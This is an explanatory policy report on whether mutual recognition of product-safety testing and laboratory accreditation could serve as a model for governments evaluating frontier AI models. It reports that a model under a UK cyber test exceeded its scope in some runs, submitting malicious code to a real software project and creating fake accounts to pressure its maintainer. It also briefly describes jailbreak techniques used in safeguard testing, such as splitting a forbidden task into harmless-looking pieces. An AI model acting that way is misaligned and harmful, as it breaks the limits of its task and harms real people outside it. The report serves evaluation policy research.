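# Mutual recognition of test results in product safety as a precedent for AI evaluation

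## What does it mean for one country to accept another's test?

Mutual recognition is an arrangement in which each party accepts test results, certificates or approvals issued under the other's system. Governments mostly use it in trade, to spare manufacturers from repeating tests and approvals. For example, a radio that has passed its tests in the country where it was made can enter the partner country without being tested again. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, a working paper for the OECD (an economic policy organisation of mostly rich countries), counted more than 130 such agreements worldwide. The most common subjects were telecoms equipment, electronics and manufacturing standards for medicines.

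These agreements cover conformity assessment, which means checking by testing, inspection or certification that a product meets stated requirements. It takes place before the product goes on sale, unlike market surveillance, in which officials look for unsafe goods already in the shops.

Governments have recently begun testing the most capable AI models. Developers often release the same model in many countries at about the same time, so several governments may want to test it, and one might prefer to rely on another's work. Whether it could depends on what a country accepts when it accepts a foreign test. An ordinary radio is a useful example from product safety because almost every step of its approval produces a document.

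### From legal requirement to permission to sell

A company that wants to sell a handheld two-way radio in the United States has to start with the rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). These limit how much interference the radio may cause and how much radio energy it may expose the user's body to. Someone also has to set a method for testing radios against those limits, specifying how far the measuring antenna stands from the radio, what kind of room the test takes place in, and what setting the transmitter is on.

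A laboratory then makes the measurements and writes a report. The FCC's *Approval Guide* describes two routes from this point. Equipment with the greatest potential to disturb other radio services needs certification, which the FCC calls its most rigorous procedure. For certification, the laboratory must be recognised by the FCC and accredited, which means that an independent body has formally confirmed it is competent and impartial for a specified kind of work. The company sends the report to a certification body, an outside organisation recognised by the FCC, whose reviewers check the results against the rules. If they are satisfied, they upload the file to an FCC database and issue a grant of certification. The company may then label, import and sell the radio.

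For equipment less likely to cause radio interference, the supplier can itself declare that the product meets the rules, and the testing laboratory does not need FCC recognition. Under either procedure, a later design change may require new approval.

If the company next turns to Japan, the Japanese authorities could repeat every one of these steps. They have their own limits, and they could insist on their own test method, a laboratory in Japan, a Japanese certifier to read the report, and a separate permission to sell. Products were traditionally tested and certified in the importing economy, according to APEC's *Guide for Conformity Assessment Bodies*, a handbook from the forum of Pacific Rim economies. Much of the burden was waiting. Correia de Brito and colleagues relay an account from Lucent, a maker of telephone equipment, in which a supplier would bring models and technical staff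 into the importing country, queue for testing, and then queue again for certification. Few suppliers could do this in many countries at once, so the delays added up.

Only some of this repetition is pure duplication. If Japan sets a different limit, or sets it for a different frequency band, a measurement made under the American rule may not include the number a Japanese official needs.

### Four things a country can accept

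A country that wants to repeat fewer tests has to decide how far to trust another country's process. It can accept that a foreign laboratory is competent. It can go further and accept the data in that laboratory's report, the certificate a foreign certifier issues based on that data, or the foreign regulator's decision to allow the product onto the market.

Telecoms agreements have separate rules for accepting test data and accepting certificates. *Mutual Recognition Agreements for Conformity Assessment of Telecommunications Equipment*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes two phases. In Phase I, the parties recognise each other's laboratories and accept their test reports. In Phase II, they do the same for certification bodies and their certificates. The APEC telecoms arrangement has a separate appendix of procedures for each phase, according to the text held by NIST, and economies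 can join one phase at a time. The United States and Japan signed their own agreement in 2007 and began to apply it in 2010. According to NIST, the two countries accept each other's certificates under this agreement, so the company in the example could have an American certification body approve its radio for Japan.

| What the second country accepts | What it still does for itself | Example |
|---|---|---|
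| The tester's competence | Decides whether to use the tester's reports at all | Accreditation bodies recognise each other's work in voluntary networks that do not bind governments |
| The test data | Reviews the report, certifies and approves | Phase I of the APEC telecoms arrangement |
| The certificate | Writes the rules and polices the market | Phase II; the US–Japan agreement |
| The decision to allow the product | Polices the market and keeps a list of exceptions | The arrangement between Australia and New Zealand |

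Accepting a foreign decision is a much larger commitment than accepting a foreign certificate. NIST stresses that under a telecoms agreement the importing party's technical requirements always apply, so an American certifier who approves a radio for Japan does so under Japanese rules. Australia and New Zealand go further and allow goods that can lawfully be sold in one country to be sold in the other, even where the two countries' rules differ. Correia de Brito and colleagues found only one other example of this for goods, the internal market of the European Union, and both cases grew out of unusually deep economic integration. Other fields set different limits. Aviation authorities usually still conduct their own, narrower review of an imported aircraft, and the countries that certify IT security products under the Common Criteria scheme recognise only some of each other's certificates.

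An ordinary mutual recognition agreement therefore lets a manufacturer use one laboratory for both markets, but that laboratory may have to measure the same radio twice, against two sets of limits. This reduces shipping, queues and uncertainty, but the saving is limited. Correia de Brito and colleagues argue that most of the cost of technical barriers to trade comes from differences between the rules themselves, which these agreements don't change.

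### Harmonisation, equivalence and one-sided acceptance

Harmonisation means countries adopt the same rules. For many industrial products, the European Union sets common safety objectives in law and refers to voluntary European standards that satisfy them. A manufacturer who meets the requirements can affix the CE mark and sell throughout the Union. For riskier products, an approved outside body must certify the product first. Member states need no recognition agreements among themselves for these goods because everyone tests against the same requirements. Still, harmonisation and recognition are separate decisions. Two countries with identical limits for radios could each still demand a test in its own laboratory, and countries with different limits could trust each other's laboratories to apply both.

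When one country finds another's rules equivalent to its own, the two sets of rules remain different. One country might require thicker insulation on an appliance where another requires an automatic cut-off, and the first might conclude that both protect the user from shock equally well. The importing country makes this judgement at its own discretion, often product by product. A telecoms agreement doesn't require this judgement, because the foreign laboratory tests to the importer's rules.

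In one-sided acceptance, a country accepts another's test results without having its own accepted in return. Japan has done this on a small scale, designating seven foreign bodies to assess electrical appliances because this was more practical than negotiating a treaty, according to Correia de Brito and colleagues. The United States has done it on a far larger scale. In 2014 the FCC created a process for recognising accredited laboratories in countries that had no operational agreement with the United States, and it went on to recognise hundreds of them, according to its *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026), a proposal to end the practice. Neenan (2026), in *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment*, reported that Chinese laboratories tested more than 82 percent of the new devices approved for sale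 in the United States in 2025. One-sided acceptance saves manufacturers as much as a treaty would, but it gives American laboratories nothing in return, which became the ground for ending it.

### What trade law asks for

Article 6 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to accept the results of other members' conformity assessment "whenever possible", even if the foreign procedures differ from their own. The duty applies only if the importing member is satisfied that those procedures give an assurance of conformity equivalent to its own. It may first want to consult on the competence of the foreign bodies, and it must take verified compliance with international guides, for instance through accreditation, as a sign of competence. The article also encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition agreements when another member asks, and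 to admit foreign bodies to their own assessment procedures on terms no worse than domestic bodies get.

The obligation is weak because the importing country decides for itself whether it is satisfied. In practice, it pushes governments towards using accreditation as a common basis for accepting test results. In 2024, the WTO's Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade agreed guidelines that note accreditation's value in getting results accepted abroad, according to *New TBT Committee Guidelines on Conformity Assessment* by ILAC, the international network of laboratory accreditation bodies.

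### What an AI evaluation is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The same model can hold a conversation, write software, summarise scientific literature and operate other programs for a user. Its developer trains a very large neural network on text and other data, then trains it further to behave as the developer wants. Because no engineer specifies in advance everything the finished model will be able to do, people find out through tests called evaluations.

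A capability test measures what a model can do. In a typical cybersecurity test, evaluators set up an isolated computer network with a known weakness, give the model software tools, and record whether it breaks in. They run the task many times, because the model may act differently on each attempt, and report the share of successes. In biology, they may ask the model to work out why a laboratory procedure failed and compare its answers with those of specialists. The score depends heavily on elicitation, the prompting, tools and tuning that an evaluator uses to draw out what the model can do, so a poor score can result from too little effort by the evaluator as well as from a weak model.

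A safeguard test measures how well the developer's protections withstand attack. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with making a weapon, and often add filters that screen inputs and outputs. Evaluators try to get past these protections by rephrasing a forbidden request, hiding it in a story or breaking it into harmless-looking pieces. They record how often they succeed or how many hours of skilled work it took. A highly capable model may have strong safeguards and a less capable one hardly any, so capability tests and safeguard tests can point to different levels of risk.

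Governments want someone other than the developer to run such tests, partly because the developer has a financial interest in a good result. Some of the relevant knowledge, especially about weapons, is secret, and a state can use it in a test without publishing it. Officials also want to learn of new abilities in time to prepare for them. Several countries have therefore set up government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to test AI models.

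Unlike the radio's approval process, this AI testing produces results and reports, but there is seldom a legal limit for the result to satisfy or an approval that lets the model go on sale. The European Union has come closest to the language of product safety in its AI Act. *Recital 127 Recognition of conformity results from third countries*, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, cites the WTO agreement and calls on the European Commission to pursue mutual recognition agreements with other countries. Foreign assessment bodies would have to meet the Act's requirements, and the Union would need an agreement with their home country. The recital covers assessment of what the Act calls high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but does not address frontier models as such.

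### What recognition appears to need

An American certificate for a radio can count in Japan. Judging by the product agreements, whether one government's evaluation of a frontier model could similarly count in another jurisdiction depends on five conditions: a shared test, a trusted tester, comparable results, a stable product and political consent.

An American laboratory can test products for the Japanese market only because Japan has requirements for it to apply. The two governments need not have the same rules, but each must know what it wants measured and be willing to tell the other. Trust in the tester has been harder to establish. In 1998, after four years of negotiation, the United States and the European Union concluded an agreement covering six product sectors. Correia de Brito and colleagues found that it only ever worked in three of them, which covered about a fifth of the trade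 originally foreseen. In medicines, medical devices and electrical safety, American agencies had a long tradition of doing their own checking, and even after the agreement was signed they lacked the confidence to give up that control.

Test results have to be comparable across laboratories. If two competent laboratories test the same radio and get very different figures, neither figure is much use to a foreign official. The product also has to stay the same after the test, or at least change in ways that someone tracks, which is why the FCC has rules on which modifications need a new filing. A developer can alter an AI model's training, its filters or the tools connected to it after an evaluation, and any of these changes may affect the result.

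Political consent is partly independent of the other four. In April 2026 an FCC statement argued that a country wanting recognition for its laboratories should sign a reciprocal agreement, and on 29 October the commissioners voted unanimously to ban Chinese laboratories from testing US electronics. The ban is due to take effect in December 2028, according to Evertiq's *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026). It covers any country that denies reciprocal treatment to American laboratories, so laboratories there will lose their recognition regardless of how well they test.

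## How often is the same frontier model tested by different governments?

Manufacturers wanted mutual recognition because they were already repeating the same radio test in one country after another. AI developers aren't in that position yet. Only the United Kingdom and the United States have regularly tested leading Western models before release, and they need the developers' consent. The two governments have sometimes tested the same model for the same danger. Most of the repetition that developers worry about would arise only if several governments made testing compulsory.

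### Who tests, and on what footing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power to demand access to a model, so developers give it access voluntarily, often before release, and can stop doing so. In September 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the decision caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute.

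CAISI, the American counterpart, also works by agreement. In August 2024, then called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI can therefore test models from five developers under these agreements, but the agreements don't show which models it has tested or how thoroughly. It can also test models without an agreement if their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. The Chinese developer DeepSeek does this, and CAISI published an evaluation of several of its models in September 2025.

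From 2 August 2026, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's information is not enough to judge whether it complies with the Act, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. The Commission can demand access to the model through its programming interface or to its source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Act doesn't require a Commission test before a model is sold. The developer is responsible for routine evaluation, and the Commission may never test a given model.

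China requires checks before launch. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if it offers the public in mainland China a generative AI service that could sway opinion or mobilise people. Guidance from China's cybersecurity standards committee in 2024 called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, on topics ranging from subversion of state power to discrimination and privacy. The Financial Times reported the same year that officials also questioned the models directly, often on politically sensitive subjects. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't offer their models in mainland China, so this review doesn't add to the tests their models already go through.

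Other countries do less testing on their own. Several belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten government institutes and offices. They have mostly taken part in joint exercises, in which members test the same model to compare methods.

| Government | Footing | When it tests |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Voluntary access | Before and after release |
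| United States | Agreements with five developers; none needed for downloadable models | Before and after release |
| European Union | Legal power since 2 August 2026 | When the Commission has grounds to |
| China | Legal requirement for many public services | Before launch, largely on content |

### What governments tested in recent models

A developer usually describes the testing of a new model in a system card, a long report it publishes at release. Anthropic has recently released each of its most capable models in two forms. Fable is for general use and has safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is the same model with some of those safeguards relaxed, and is available only to vetted users.

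Kelly's account implies that AISI had tested Mythos 5 before its release in June 2026. In July the institute discovered that some of its cyber tests of the model had gone wrong. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. As was then standard in AISI's cyber tests, the model had internet access and ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reported that in the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The institute found no real-world harm.

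The next model came out without a British test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, states that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house, and names three private companies as outside testers of the cyber safeguards.

AISI also tested the next model, Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card, lists a section on AISI's testing in the chapter on alignment, which deals with whether a model reliably acts as intended. The known test of Mythos 5 was about hacking, so a reader who knew only that AISI had tested both models might assume the tests were more alike than they were.

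The most recent evidence for OpenAI concerns GPT-6 Astra, since succeeded by GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI describes internal and external testing against jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safeguards). Press coverage of the system card also mentions cyber results from AISI.

When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it said it had given AISI early access to the model. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) sets out Google's own risk domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; automated machine-learning research; and harmful manipulation, with exploratory work on misalignment. Governments are interested in much the same risks. Google has since moved on to Gemini 4. It has not always been open about who tests its models. Fortune (2025) reported that Google did not answer direct questions about whether it had submitted an earlier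 model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to American or British government evaluators.

So AISI has had some role at all three companies. CAISI also has agreements with all three and may have tested the same models without publishing anything, particularly where the work involved national security. Outsiders can't tell exactly how many of the newest models both have tested.

### Which tests overlap

A second government's test repeats the first only if one result could have replaced the other. Both governments would need to have asked the same question about the same version of the model, with similar access. Two tests can both be called "cyber testing" and still measure different things. AISI's exercise with Mythos 5 tested capabilities, while the private companies that attacked Fable 5.1 were testing its safeguards, so neither result could replace the other. The versions tested may also differ, because Anthropic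 gives outside evaluators different iterations, some with training against harmful behaviour and some without.

OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had looked for ways to hijack ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for the user, and had found two new security weaknesses. AISI had tested the same product's safeguards against biological misuse. The tests covered different risks, so neither government could have used the other's results in place of its own.

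That same month, Anthropic said that CAISI and AISI had both attacked the filters it uses to stop Claude from helping with weapons, which is closer to duplication. The repetition may still have been useful, because an attacker needs only one way past the filters and two teams are likely to try different ones.

In late 2024 the American and British institutes also tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Both institutes covered several of the same subjects, including hacking and software development. But they planned the work together and published one joint report on each model, so for the developers it was closer to one exercise with two teams than to two separate inspections. The cybersecurity tests also differed, as the American team used a public collection of challenges while most of the British team's challenges were its own.

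That makes at least three clear cases in which two governments tested the same model, or the same safeguards, for the same kind of danger. All three involved the United States and the United Kingdom, which coordinated on at least two of them. The true number is probably higher, because much of this work is unpublished.

DeepSeek's models are different because the Chinese and American governments check them for different things. A Chinese company that launches a chatbot at home has to satisfy officials about its content, and CAISI may then download the same model and test its abilities and security. A Chinese finding that a chatbot avoids forbidden political content is almost no help to an American official who wants to know how easily someone could hijack it. Recognition would therefore save little testing here, even if the two governments trusted each other.

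### What a government test costs the developer

No developer or government appears to have published figures for how much staff time or money repeated government testing takes, or how long it delays a release. The complaint that it is burdensome is therefore based on reasoning about what a test involves.

Private testing gives a rough sense of how much work a test takes. Trajectory Labs, one of the companies that attacked Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent roughly 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, according to Anthropic. Ten tests of that length would take about 740 hours, less than half of one person's working year. A government test of what a model can do with its safeguards off may take much longer.

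The developer also does work that isn't included in the tester's hours. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaches, and someone at Anthropic had to read the transcripts and assess each one. In one, the model had found and patched a flaw, which Anthropic's policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into pieces that looked harmless on their own. A developer that gives several governments access would have to answer questions and check findings for all of them, and the specialists who can do this are probably busiest in the weeks before a release.

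Security may be a larger expense than staff hours, and it seems a better argument against duplicate testing. A government that wants to measure a model's full abilities needs a version with few or no safeguards, and a safe place to run it. The Mythos 5 incident showed that even AISI, one of the most experienced institutes, could get this wrong. AISI has since worked extensively on its sandboxing (isolating tests from outside systems) and monitoring. It also investigated why the model had behaved as it did, while Anthropic ran a separate analysis, and the two published on the same day in October. If ten governments each wanted to run such tests, all ten would have to build secure facilities, and a mistake at any one could affect people outside the test.

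A test before release delays a model only if the developer waits for the result. The voluntary arrangements don't require developers to wait, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without a British test.

### What compulsory testing would add

Proposals to make testing mandatory would change this. Suppose four governments each required three weeks with a model before it could go on sale. If they tested at the same time, the developer would lose three weeks and have to support four teams at once. If they tested in turn, the delay would be twelve weeks. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and announced its successor on 9 November, just under ten weeks later. At that pace, if the governments tested in turn, the last would still be testing one model when the next was ready.

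More laws do not necessarily require more tests. Anthropic uses a single compliance framework, which includes hiring outside evaluators, for both California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose models. One round of testing can serve both jurisdictions because both make the developer responsible for evaluation and neither requires an official to run the test. Governments would begin to repeat tests if they insisted on running them themselves, as the importing countries in the radio trade once did.

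Developers have objected to that prospect for years. In 2024 Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, told Politico that AI companies could not be "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction". He said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. A company that releases one model worldwide has some reason to want this settled early, because governments may be slow to give up testing programmes they have already built, as American agencies were with medical devices and electrical goods.

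The reply is that governments still test too little for duplication to be the main problem. Politico reported that at the time of Clegg's remark, neither Meta nor OpenAI had given the British institute pre-release access to test its upcoming models. Access has widened considerably since then, but it still depends on the company, as the Mythos 5.1 decision showed. If Britain had agreed to rely on American tests of that model, or America on British ones, the agreement would have been only as useful as the tests the other country had actually done.

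Tests can also change a developer's estimate of risk. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. AISI had published its report on Mythos 5 four weeks earlier.

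## How does a laboratory's report come to be accepted abroad?

A Japanese official who receives a test report from a laboratory in Texas has probably never seen the laboratory and can't tell from the report alone whether the staff are competent. To check for itself, Japan would have to send inspectors to every foreign laboratory whose reports it wanted to use. Most countries rely instead on accreditation bodies, which inspect the laboratories in their own country and inspect one another. Until the end of 2025, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) was the organisation that linked these bodies for laboratory work.

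### From the laboratory to the worldwide arrangement

The laboratory must meet ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or NATA in Australia, sends assessors to check that it does. The accreditation body must itself meet ISO/IEC 17011, and staff from accreditation bodies in other countries check this in a peer evaluation.

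Regional groups organise these visits. One is the Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation (APAC), which is separate from APEC, the governments' forum. Europe, Africa, the Americas and the Arab countries have their own groups. A worldwide arrangement links these groups, so an official in Germany who trusts the German accreditation body has a reason to trust a laboratory in Australia.

The last count in ILAC's *Update from the Secretariat*, from October 2025, was 121 signatories representing 122 economies. Together they had accredited more than 114,600 laboratories. If each pair of signatories had negotiated its own agreement, they would have needed 7,260 agreements.

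On 1 January 2026, ILAC merged with the International Accreditation Forum, which had done similar work for certifiers. The new body, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), announced a single arrangement that covers everything the two older ones did. Existing accreditations remain valid, and the regional groups still run the peer evaluations. UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI* (2026) reports that the organisation now uses the shorter name Global ACI and has members from 142 countries. Laboratories can keep using the old logos for now, as NATA's *Why Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated matters* (2026) told Australian businesses.

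### What the laboratory has to show

ISO/IEC 17025 applies to any kind of testing, from drinking water to steel cable. It sets conditions for whichever methods the laboratory uses and contains no test methods of its own.

The methods must be valid, meaning they measure what they are supposed to measure under the conditions in which the laboratory will use them. A laboratory that follows a published method only has to show that its staff and equipment can carry it out properly. If it invents or alters a method, it must also show that the method itself is valid, for example by measuring items whose true values it already knows, or by varying the temperature to see whether the result changes.

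Measurements must also be traceable. For a radio test, this means that a chain of calibrations, each against a more accurate instrument, links the laboratory's power meter to a standard kept by a national measurement institute. These institutes compare their standards with each other, which is why a power reading taken in Texas can be compared with one taken in Tokyo.

No measurement is exact, so the laboratory has to estimate the uncertainty, usually as a range that contains the true value with about 95 percent confidence. Suppose the legal limit for a radio is 10.6 units and the laboratory measures 10.4, with an uncertainty of 0.3. The true value could be anywhere from 10.1 to 10.7, so the radio may be over the limit. The laboratory needs a rule for deciding whether such a radio passes, and an official abroad needs to know the rule and the uncertainty to interpret the result.

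A laboratory can do all of this conscientiously and still get wrong answers. Proficiency tests are meant to catch that. An organiser sends the same item, or identical samples, to several laboratories, and they measure it without knowing the right answer. ILAC's signatories had accredited more than 810 organisers of such tests by October 2025. One common way to score the results is the En score:

En = (lab value − reference value) / √(U_lab² + U_ref²)

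U_lab is the uncertainty the laboratory claims for its own measurement. U_ref is the uncertainty of the reference value, which often comes from a national measurement institute. The laboratory passes if the score is between −1 and 1.

Suppose the reference value is 10.0 with an uncertainty of 0.2, and the laboratory reports 10.4 with an uncertainty of 0.3. The difference is 0.4. The squared uncertainties, 0.04 and 0.09, add up to 0.13, and the square root of that is about 0.36. Dividing 0.4 by 0.36 gives 1.11, which is above the limit of 1, so the laboratory fails.

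The laboratory fails because its error was larger than the two uncertainties can explain. If it had claimed an uncertainty of 0.4, the same measurement would have scored 0.89 and passed. A laboratory could therefore protect itself by routinely claiming a very wide uncertainty, but then fewer of its results would show whether a product meets the limit, giving customers a reason to go elsewhere.

### One peer evaluation, step by step

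An accreditation body is useful abroad only if its assessors would notice a bad laboratory. The procedures APAC (2026) issued in February describe how other accreditation bodies check this.

1. **Application.** The accreditation body applies at least six months before the date it wants. It must have been fully operational for at least three years, which includes taking organisations through a whole accreditation cycle with its own staff. It must also have accredited at least two organisations in each activity it wants recognised, such as testing or inspection. APAC's members vote on whether to proceed.
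2. **Team.** An APAC committee appoints a team leader, who chooses evaluators from other accreditation bodies. Their employers donate their time, while the applicant pays for travel, under rules that go down to the class of airline seat. The applicant can object to members of the team. APAC excludes anyone whose own organisation has done consultancy for the applicant in the last three years.
3. **Documents.** Three months before the visit, the applicant sends its procedures and an account of how it meets the requirements. The team leader normally replies with problems and questions at least 30 days before the team arrives.
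4. **Visit.** This normally lasts seven days. The team reads files from past assessments and checks whether the applicant sent assessors with the right expertise. The evaluators also watch the applicant's assessors at work on a real assessment, at least once for each main activity.
5. **Findings.** At a closing meeting, the team lists each requirement that the applicant doesn't meet. The applicant normally has one month, and at most three, to find the causes, correct them and send evidence.
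6. **Decision.** A panel of at least two people, neither from the team leader's organisation, reviews the report. The members then vote in a 30-day ballot. The evaluators can't cast their organisations' votes, and the applicant, if it has a vote, must abstain. The members can't admit it until it has dealt with every failure the team found.

APAC aims to finish the whole process within six months of starting the evaluation, and repeats it at least every four years. It can suspend a member, normally for up to six months, or expel it. An expelled body must normally wait two years before reapplying.

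The evaluators watch assessors observe technicians and check whether the assessors ask the right questions. They don't test any products. A foreign regulator is even further removed from the testing, because APAC doesn't normally publish evaluation reports, although an accreditation body may show its own report to interested parties. Most regulators will know only that the accreditation body is a signatory.

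### What accreditation doesn't guarantee

Accreditation covers a scope, which is a list of the tests the assessors found the laboratory competent to perform. A laboratory accredited to measure radio emissions may have no accreditation for battery safety. Even within the scope, the assessors have examined only a sample of the laboratory's work, and they haven't approved any product.

Regulators can also refuse the report, because the arrangement doesn't bind governments. For example, accreditation won't exempt Chinese laboratories from the American ban. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated does encourage governments to refer to the arrangement in their laws.

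Accreditation is probably better at catching incompetence than dishonesty. In November 2020, South Korea's National Radio Research Agency announced that about 380 companies had obtained approval for some 1,700 devices with false test reports. The reports named the American site of Bay Area Compliance Laboratories as the place of testing, which Korea recognised under its telecoms arrangement with the United States. The agency said unrecognised sites in China had done the tests. The devices may have been good, but Korea was relying on the competence of a laboratory that hadn't tested them.

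In 2017 the British government disclosed that staff at a Manchester laboratory of Randox Testing Services, which held ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation, might have manipulated forensic toxicology data. Police had to review more than 10,000 criminal cases, most of them traffic offences such as drug-driving. An assessor who visits by appointment and reads a selection of files will struggle to detect records that were altered beforehand. Proficiency tests may not help much either, since the laboratory usually knows which sample is the test and can take extra care with it.

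Nobody can infer how common falsification is from two scandals among more than 100,000 laboratories, because an unknown number of false reports go unnoticed. In both cases, though, the false results would have reached officials under an accredited laboratory's name, and the officials had no easy way of telling they were false.

### Could existing accreditation bodies cover AI?

Accreditation bodies already do some work in AI. They accredit the firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI activities, including who is responsible for assessing risks. Anthropic obtained this certification in January 2025. But it covers the company's management, so a government that wanted to know how well Claude can break into a computer network would need other evidence.

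Accreditation bodies could in principle use ISO/IEC 17025 for tests of the models themselves. The standard is general enough, and laboratories that evaluate the security of software products already work under it. Using it would also be the fastest way into the worldwide arrangement. An accreditation body founded in January 2027 could not apply to APAC until 2030, but an existing signatory with two successful peer evaluations can apply to add a new activity once it has accredited one organisation for that activity.

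The harder problem is deciding what the assessors would check, starting with the test method. The closest thing to an agreed method is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide for outside evaluators. It covers tests that software can grade, often using another language model. It leaves out attacks on a model's safeguards, most of the issues specific to testing agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. These omissions include much of what governments most want to know about. For instance, AISI's cyber tests of Mythos 5 were agent tests.

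An assessor would find no unit of hacking ability comparable to the watt, because no measurement institute maintains one. The guide recommends checking automated grades against human judgement on a representative sample. This loosely resembles calibration, but two evaluators could each do it carefully with different human graders and end up with different standards.

Proficiency tests are feasible, since an organiser could freeze a model and give several evaluators the same copy, but scoring them would be awkward. Suppose the reference team gets the model to complete 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks, with an uncertainty of 5 percentage points. Another team, also claiming an uncertainty of 5 points, gets 55 percent. The En score is 15 divided by about 7.07, or 2.12, which is a clear failure. Yet the second team may be better at elicitation, and if its successes are genuine, a government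 should worry about its figure rather than the reference team's. Reading too high is as much an error as reading too low for a radio laboratory, but a high result for a dangerous capability may mean that the reference was wrong.

A programme that NIST launched in July 2026 compares AI models by running them on the same data with the same metrics. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), it also keeps the test data out of the models' training sets. Although the programme resembles a proficiency test, it doesn't show whether evaluators are competent, which would require different evaluators to test the same model.

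### Proposals for checking AI evaluators

A radio laboratory can measure a radio for as long as it needs to, but an AI evaluator usually depends on the developer for access, and a good team can do poor work if it gets only three days. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, an evaluators' group, addressed this with AEF-1, a standard for the minimum operating conditions of independent evaluations. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises these conditions. The evaluator should at least be able to send the model open-ended queries, and ideally have access to its internals. It also needs enough computing power and time to explore and repeat tests, and the freedom to choose its methods and present its own findings.

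AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time, so the same team could meet it with one developer and fall short with another. This makes it a poor substitute for accreditation but a useful addition. An accredited evaluator's report could go to a foreign government with a statement of what access and how much time the developer allowed. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), likewise calls for evaluators to state which risks or opportunities they were testing for and what settings the results apply to.

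*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) goes much further, calling for outside auditors to examine the whole company, including its information security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. It grades audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much the auditor has to take on trust. It recommends level 1, roughly the best of current practice, as a starting point for all frontier developers, and level 2, which gives auditors more access to private information, as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, according to the paper.

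To keep the auditors honest, Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialities. An "auditor of auditors" would oversee the programme and could revoke accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit companies listed in the United States.

The levels could help a foreign government, because a report marked "level 2" would show how much the auditor could see. The PCAOB, an American body, is a less promising model for recognition between countries because it inspects foreign audit firms itself, and until 2022 it couldn't fully inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. An AI version would need something like peer evaluation before other countries had much reason to rely on it.

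Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or audit AI, or may do so in future, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. Several also helped to write AEF-1. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it would be a practical problem for accreditation. Assessors would have to understand elicitation well enough to spot a weak test, and most people who do probably work for developers or for the evaluators they would be assessing.

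Some practitioners want accreditation anyway. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, said it was the infrastructure he would build first, because clients can't tell which evaluators can do the work. Fathom campaigns for independent verification of AI, so it isn't a neutral source, but other evidence supports Brown's complaint. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems integrated into larger ones, found that most had no external, independent auditor. More than half of the documents didn't specify an auditor's role.

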